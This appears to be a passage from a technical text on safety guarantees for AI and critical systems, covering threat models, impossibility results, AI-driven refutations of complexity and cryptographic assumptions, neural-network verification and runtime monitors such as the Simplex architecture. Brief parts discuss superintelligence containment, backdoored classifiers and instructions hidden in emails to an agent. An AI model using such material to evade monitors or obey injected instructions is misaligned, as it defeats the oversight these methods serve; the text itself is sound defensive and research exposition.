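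Nuclear regulators describe a specific event that plants must be designed to withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *design-basis threat* is a group of well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs, who may have help from an insider. The exact numbers are secret. Plant operators must be able to defeat this group, and the commission tests them with mock attacks, which would be hard to stage if the threat were vaguer. However, regulators might choose the event based on what operators can afford. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the commission had left some weapons out of the threat after the industry objected, giving the appearance that the threat depended on what was feasible to defend against.

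Aviation regulators allow any one type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is based on a rough calculation. Historically there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed all system faults together one accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left each condition one accident per billion hours. A rate suits parts that wear out at random but not hijackers, because they choose when to act.

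Machine-learning researchers usually specify a set of inputs. For images, a common choice is every picture that differs from a given one by at most 8/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, a change that people barely notice. Because the set is exactly defined, researchers can prove things about every picture in it. But they chose it more for mathematical convenience than because of any study of what attackers do.

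### Targets that are too weak or too strong

A system can meet its design target and still fail if the target is too weak. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had assessed it against a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it did not rebuild the plant's defences. In 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

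Gilmer and colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that few real attackers have to limit themselves to changes too small to see. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A proof about tiny pixel changes still correctly rules out one kind of fragility, but it does not protect the car from that person. For any target, it helps to ask how easily an adversary could do something the target leaves out.

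A target can also be so strong that it rules out useful behavior. Suppose an image classifier's answer must stay the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than half the brightness range. Any picture can be turned into the same plain grey rectangle within that limit, so the classifier has to give every picture the same label. Similarly, a rule that an untrusted email must have no influence at all on an agent's actions, known as *noninterference*, would stop the agent from replying to the email.

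A target can also be sensible but out of reach for now. Nevo and colleagues judged that AI companies could not yet achieve the highest of their five security levels, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national-security agencies. Such a target can still guide research, but a company cannot rely on having that level of security now. It may do better to meet a lower level and keep its most dangerous models off the network.

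### What impossibility results rule out

Some people argue that any worthwhile safety target is provably unreachable. They often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

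Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete the salary file. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P where it cannot touch the file, and deletes the file once P has finished. The new program deletes the file if and only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore tell, for any program, whether it eventually stops, and Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

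The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every program, which designers rarely need. They can use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and reject whatever it cannot approve, though programmers then have to rewrite some safe programs. Designers can also choose a program that is easy to prove correct, as the seL4 team did when it wrote its kernel in a restricted form of C. And they can run a program they don't understand within limits they do understand. Boeing's engineers never had to predict what the helicopter's camera software would do, because the kernel restricted what that software could access.

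Designers have less freedom with neural networks, because training sets the details. But an ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops, so Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about it. The obstacle is the computation a proof may take. Alfonseca and colleagues' 2021 result that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence has the same limitation as Rice's theorem. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people, but engineers can build a restrictive container without such a procedure.

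More recently, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer, and *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. A system counts as an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

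Panigrahy and Sharan's simplest case is a system A that judges whether programs always stop. They construct a program G that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A safe system cannot answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever, so G does stop. A person who assumes that A is safe can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. They extended the proof to systems that behave randomly and to problems in planning and graph search. They also found a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

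The theorem rules out a single verifier that is never wrong, that people accept is never wrong, and that can prove everything people can. The paper's title suggests a much broader claim. One failure on a specially built program disqualifies a system as AGI, even if it outperforms people on everything else. "Safe" refers only to the truth of the system's answers, so the theorem does not address what an agent might do with a company's money. It also does not prevent an engineer from proving that a flight controller always responds in time, since the controller doesn't consult its own verifier and then do the opposite. Another verifier that assumes A is safe can prove that G stops, although it will have its own unanswerable program.

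Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real systems may rely on more practical definitions of safety and trust. Their result is most relevant to an AI system that has to approve a successor as capable as itself, because the successor might reason about the system that checks it.

### A hardness assumption that turned out to be false

Unlike Rice's and Shannon's theorems, most claims that a problem is too hard for an attacker depend on unproved assumptions, because nobody knows how to prove the claims outright. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow defended the use of such assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He admitted that nobody could be fully confident in some of them, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

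That one lasted another ten years. The hypothesis and its weaker relative, the *exponential-time hypothesis* (ETH), concern a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, faster methods could exist, but for some constant c greater than zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

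In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted ETH with an algorithm that Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent of its running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for any constant c > 0 once n is large enough. The strong hypothesis is also false, because it implies ETH. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

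Many other results assumed ETH or its strong version. One showed that, if ETH held, no method for finding k people who all know each other in a network of n could do much better than checking every group of k. The proof is still correct, but ETH is false, so the result no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard, because, as Fortnow stresses, the failure of ETH and its strong version does not make their consequences false.

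Two other assumptions were disproved in the same period, with worse consequences, as Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers believed that the time needed grew essentially as n², but Anthropic found a method that takes about n^1.9992. Some 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so the matching claims about them are now false, not just unsupported. A conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network was disproved in a similar way. Gasarch suggests replacing the old conjectures with weaker ones, such as a minimum of n^1.5 for 3SUM, at least until AI disproves those as well.

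The practical effect has been tiny so far. For a list of a billion numbers, the improvement from n² to n^1.9992 is less than 2%, even ignoring the method's overheads. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods in existing practical solvers.

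The refutation also leaves many hardness claims intact. It does not settle whether P equals NP, the broader question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Nor does it affect guarantees that never used a hardness assumption, such as seL4's correctness proof. Where researchers had used ETH to argue that checking some class of systems must be slow, its failure removes a reason to think designers cannot do better.

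### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, the two companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving up the replacement of their own affected cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

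The statement does not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected outside experts' reactions to an earlier US government warning. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thought RSA, an older method, might be acceptable for a while. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that both were affected. The companies have not confirmed either view.

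A security proof for such a system usually has the form "if this problem is hard, then no attacker can read the messages". Like the theorems based on ETH, these proofs remain correct, but we now have less reason to believe the premise for the affected systems. This is most serious for secrecy, because better encryption next year will not protect messages that have already been copied, and the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Signatures are easier to protect, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it.

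Some guarantees depend on cryptography even though their proofs contain none. One example is the proof that the email agent cannot open the salary file. If the administrator logs in over the internet and an attacker can forge that login, the attacker can change the agent's permissions. The rebuilt DARPA quadcopter relies on authenticated messages, so it would be exposed in the same way. By contrast, the 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors in classifiers assumes only that some secure signature scheme exists, so breaking a particular scheme does not refute it.

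The companies and the US government recommend moving to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because these rest on different mathematics. Several of the standards use *structured lattices*, grids of points in many dimensions with extra regularity that makes the cryptography more efficient. But a few days earlier, Anthropic had published a method by which a large quantum computer could exploit this regularity. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that two of the main structured-lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

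"Hard" here has its theoretical meaning, which is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers who examined the results, estimated how much computation it would take to attack the systems people actually use. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either current lattice standard. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The new method needs so many partly because it gains its advantage as one particular dimension grows, and the standards keep that dimension fixed. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives its values as 256, 512 or 1,024, depending on the standard.

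There is therefore less support for the belief that structured lattices, as they grow in this way, stay hard for quantum computers. The present standards are still secure as far as anyone knows, though CIRG expects the attack to improve. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers, which other researchers derived from the refutation of ETH. The case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient, is now stronger, because Anthropic found no better attack on them and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

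CIRG recommends that designers make each cryptographic scheme easy to replace and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Many websites already combine a lattice scheme with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, these combinations now depend mostly on the lattice scheme for their security. That would be one reason to adopt CIRG's other proposal, that standards bodies approve more kinds of scheme even if they are slower.

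## Proving bounds on a neural network's output

A proof about a neural network's output consists of arithmetic on the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on any unproved claim about hard problems. An ordinary network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this layer by layer. A program called a *verifier* can calculate limits that the output stays within for every input in a given region. If everything within those limits meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the region, including untested ones.

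The most common specification is *local robustness*, which requires the network to give the same label to every picture in a region around a given one. The region might contain every picture whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Other specifications require a predicted quantity to stay within some range, or to rise whenever a certain input rises.

### Interval bounds

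A simple example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the second computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output is their sum. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.4, the output is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. Suppose an adversary can change each input by up to 0.1, and the specification requires the output to stay above 0.9.

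*Interval bound propagation* carries a lower and an upper limit through the network:

- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- Neither range contains negative numbers, so ReLU changes nothing, and the output lies between 0.8 and 1.6.

The specification is true, but these limits don't prove it because they allow outputs as low as 0.8. In this region x₁ is never smaller than x₂, so the output equals (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The interval calculation gives 0.8 because it adds the two units' minimums, but the first occurs only when x₂ is 0.5 and the second only when x₂ is 0.3, so no input produces both.

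The interval is an over-approximation, so a verifier that uses it may fail to prove a true claim but will not prove a false one. Computing it takes little work, about as much as running the network twice. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes such bounds as typically loose. The looseness tends to build up from layer to layer.

### Linear relaxation

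A verifier can get tighter bounds by recording how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the example, it would record the output as 2x₁ and get the exact range. This works because each of the two ReLUs stays in one mode throughout the region.

If each input can move by 0.2 instead, z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. The first ReLU is then zero in part of the region and positive in the rest, so no single straight line describes it. *Linear relaxation* encloses the function between two lines. The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the range, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.15. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

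Substituting the upper line shows that the output is at most 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.15, which is never more than 1.70. Intervals would give an upper bound of 2.0, and the true maximum is 1.6. Substituting the lower line shows that the output is at least 0.6 + 0.2α. A slope of α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.6, and α = 1 gives 0.8, which is the true minimum.

CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb, while its successor alpha-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. The search may not find the best slopes, but the proof still holds because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

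### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification now requires the output to stay below 1.65. The relaxation's limit of 1.70 is too loose to prove this, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 1.6. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the first unit gives zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1.4. These cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

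*Branch-and-bound* verifiers repeat this step, splitting each case whose bound is inconclusive, until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. They can also split the range of an input instead of the sign of a ReLU. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines such splitting with linear relaxation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

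Running time depends mainly on the number of cases, which can be as high as 2ᵏ when k ReLUs can switch. Good bounds usually settle most branches early. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes for five small image networks, ranging from 163 cases for one network to 2,535 for another. The verifier normally calculates new bounds for each case. Ren and colleagues split on several ReLUs at once and skipped the cases in between, which cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

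Improvements like this don't remove the exponential worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified robustness, cites a proof that verifying ReLU networks completely is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would show that P equals NP. Memory is a more immediate limit for large networks. Standard tools keep all the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from large-scale model training to spread this data over several GPUs.

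### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The July 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 main sets, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Alpha-beta-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

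| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Results on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn, show the field's progress. When researchers first verified these networks, the verification problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

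The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved all the VGG16 problems. Some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The transformer problems allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness range, and their designers had removed the pictures that a simple method could handle. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The 94% success rate over all the sets therefore depends mostly on which problems the participants proposed.

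A guarantee depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner did. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs, because its designers had excluded most pictures with known counterexamples. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are valid. Even alpha-beta-CROWN had one answer marked incorrect, on a set in which the designers had hidden counterexamples.

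The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Users would not have to trust code like this if the tool supplied a certificate with each proof, because a much simpler program could check the certificate. The organisers hope to eventually require a certificate for every claim that a property holds.

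Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the running network. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ between machines. LeCates and Wu say that the guarantees of their tool and other leading tools hold only up to such rounding. Rounding errors matter when the output is very close to the limit, so designers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter specification than they need.

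### Training networks that are easy to verify

The methods described so far verify a network after training, with whatever weights training produced. *Certified training* trains the network to be easier to verify. For each training example, the program computes bounds on the output over a region around the example, often with intervals, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst output those bounds allow. Adversarial training uses the worst inputs a search has found, so it doesn't produce a proof.

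The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test examples that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 pictures, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

| Pictures and allowed change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
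|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. Networks trained without it label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Those trained to withstand changes of 8/255 in pixel values label less than 58% correctly, and the verifier can certify only about 35% of the images.

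A low certified accuracy can also reflect the verifier's limits. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on some pictures. If every such picture was in fact robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The results therefore don't show which network is more robust.

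*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared training methods based on interval bounds after tuning them all in the same systematic way. Some of the oldest methods performed much better than earlier papers had reported, and progress on larger input changes had stalled. The paper recommends training networks that take little computation to verify, because longer time limits yield only a few more proofs and restrict the research to groups with large computers.

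Fast verification also matters once a network is in use. A certified accuracy of 66% is measured on the test pictures. The operator has to run the verifier on each new picture to find out whether the network's output for it can be certified, and this may take several minutes.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Some networks provide a certificate for each new input with almost no extra computation. Their designers control the *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the output can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most L × d. Distance here is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

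In the two-input network, the first layer stretches distances by √2, ReLU never stretches them, and the final sum stretches them by at most √2. Multiplying these factors gives L = 2. If both inputs move by 0.1, the total distance is 0.141, so the output can move by at most 0.283 from its starting value of 1.2. The output therefore stays above 0.917, which proves that it stays above 0.9. Interval bounds could not prove this.

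A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. If the top score exceeds the second by a margin m, the label can't change until the input has moved by at least m/(√2 · L), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The √2 is needed because the same change in the input can lower the top score and raise the second. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.7, the label can't change within a distance of about 0.5. The network already computes the scores, so the certificate requires only one more division.

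This formula guarantees almost nothing about an ordinary deep network. If each of 20 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is more than 3,000. The true maximum is probably much smaller, because the layers are unlikely to all stretch the same change by their full amount. Designers therefore build layers that never stretch distances, for example by using only matrices that rotate or reflect, and train the network to produce large margins. Constraining the layers this way limits what the network can learn.

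It also made such networks hard to scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. They trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a distance of 1. To do so, they gave up attention, the central operation of a transformer, because there is no simple limit on how much it can stretch distances.

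A distance of 1 is still a very small change. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A distance of 1 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.26% of the brightness range, which is less than one step on the 255-step scale that image files normally use.

Brau and colleagues also stress that these certificates show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on every similar picture.

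### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* can certify networks that are too large or complicated for a verifier, because it treats them as black boxes. It turns the original classifier into a *smoothed classifier*, which runs the original classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Each copy has fresh random noise added to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

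Suppose there are two labels, and the original classifier chooses the first with probability p under this noise, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, among original classifiers with the same p, the first label loses votes fastest when the classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If this boundary is at a distance b from the picture, a noisy copy gets the first label with probability Φ(b/σ). Setting this equal to p gives b = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The vote is tied when the picture has moved by b, because half of the cloud is then on each side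 of the boundary. For any other original classifier with the same p, the first label still wins if the picture moves less than b.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network deployed without the noise and the vote.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it is estimated from samples, and the certificate also comes with a confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies of the input all receive the same label, the 3/n rule for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.997, which makes R 1.37. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.99997 and R is 2.0, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by less than half.

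Unlike ordinary test cases, these samples are sure to be representative as long as the random-number generator works, because the designer chooses the noise distribution and draws from it directly.

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but the extra noise hides details of the picture, which lowers p and makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. Each prediction also takes many runs of the network, which is a serious drawback for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

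### Language models

No one has obtained a useful guarantee by applying any of these methods to a whole modern language model. The closest attempt with the bounding methods is Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which used small open models such as GPT-2 (2019). It studied replacement networks, which imitate one part of a model using features that people can label. A safety auditor might read those features to see whether a request concerns, for example, growing a pathogen.

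For each word in a sentence, they enclosed the numerical codes of its synonyms in a region, so that one proof could cover every combination of synonyms. They then tried to bound the difference between the replacement network and the part it imitates. Carrying the region through the whole model made the bounds too loose to be useful, so they built a separate region at each layer from sample sentences. The resulting bounds are valid for those regions, but the earlier layers' outputs aren't guaranteed to stay inside them. For one layer of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small for the layers' proofs to be combined.

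Within these limits, a form of certified training reduced the proven difference in that layer by about 90%. Yet of the 20 features most active for the original sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under every choice of synonyms. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and even a better verifier could not prove the prediction stable in those cases.

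Two other projects narrow the problem. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces some attention units in a model the size of GPT-2 with short programs, then verifies the small mechanism that closes quotation marks for a list of 1,280 prompts. The paper says it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a restricted kind of transformer with a simpler machine that has finitely many states, and gives a test for whether the approximation is good enough to reason about the original.

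Researchers can also verify a small network that filters a language model's inputs. The sentence filters in the 2026 competition classify text on topics such as medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings, used a separate language model to convert each one to a list of 30 numbers, and computed the smallest box that contained them all. The filter had to give every point in the box the same label. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, because the box also contains points between the rewordings. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings outside the box or errors by the model that converts the text.

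Faster verifiers would not solve the more basic problem that a small region around an input rarely captures the harm people worry about. "Send the file" and "Do not send the file" differ by two words, and an agent should treat them differently. Two requests for help with the same crime may have no words in common, or be in different languages. Specifying the output is just as hard, because bounds on the next word's score don't determine whether a finished answer is dangerous. Someone who hides an instruction in a message to the email agent can add a whole paragraph, so a proof that covers only synonym swaps in an ordinary email would not apply.

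Bounds on a network's output are most useful when a few numbers can describe any situation the network will encounter. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a proof can cover a large part of its operating range. The same is true of many networks that control physical machines.

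## Verified fallbacks around an unverified controller

A machine controlled by an unverified network can still be safe if a simpler, verified component can overrule the network. At each step, the network proposes an action, and a small program checks whether the machine could still reach safety after taking it. If not, a simple backup controller acts instead. The safety proof covers only the check and the backup, so it holds whatever the network proposes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority.

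The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

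### A braking example

The check must test whether the machine is in a *safe set*, which contains only states from which the backup can prevent a failure indefinitely. A car traveling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is outside this set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, because it can't brake in time.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup is full braking, which starts after a delay of half a second and then slows the car by 5 m/s every second. A car with speed v, delay t and braking a needs a distance of

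v · t + v²/(2a)

to stop. Here that is 10 m during the delay and 40 m of braking, so the check must keep 50 m clear. It has to apply the formula to the position and speed the car would have after the proposed action, because accelerating would both use up room and lengthen the stopping distance.

The car starts with enough room to stop, and the check allows an action only if enough room will remain afterwards, so the car still has enough room after every permitted action. When the check first refuses an action, the car brakes and has enough room to stop. This proof does not depend on how the network chooses its actions, so it still holds if developers retrain or replace the network.

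On ice, the same car might slow by only 2 m/s every second. It then needs 110 m to stop, 10 m for the delay and 100 m for braking. A check that still assumes dry road lets the car come within 50 m of the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 15 m/s. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the guarantee fails because the model of the road was wrong.

The designer could assume icy roads all year. That over-approximation restores the guarantee, but even in dry weather the car would have to keep 110 m clear, or slow to about 13 m/s when it has only 50 m. The car could instead estimate the road's grip as it drives and follow more closely on dry days, but the estimate would then become part of the trusted base.

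### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this combination of an advanced controller, a monitor and a verified backup the *Simplex architecture*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update the software while a system was running. A neural network controller is much like an untested software update.

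In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. That makes sense after a faulty update, but it also permanently disables a network that makes only one mistake a day. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes returning control to the network after the danger has passed, and retraining the network in the meantime. If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the equipment. Auto GCAS instead holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

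The car's safe set has a simple formula, but most machines are too complicated for one. The monitor can instead simulate the backup, starting from the state the proposed action would lead to. It checks whether the backup reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still or, for an aircraft, circling at a safe height. The simulation takes computing time during operation, and long predictions are more sensitive to errors in the model.

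If the monitor checks the backup's plan every time, nobody has to verify the backup in advance. The backup proposes a complete route to safety, and the monitor tests it. If the backup later fails to find a new route, the machine follows the last one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that such a design is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof assumes that the monitor's simulation is accurate and that the route's final condition is safe.

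People may switch off a backup that acts too often. Auto GCAS had three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots could switch the system off, and one pilot said a single false alarm would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that the system should act only when pilots had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash.

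The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exceptions are sensible, since a sudden climb during refuelling could cause an accident, but no guarantee about the recovery manoeuvre applies in those situations.

### Shielding a system while it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, which is dangerous when the controller runs real equipment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions during both training and use.

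The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, depending on demand. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner's task is to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

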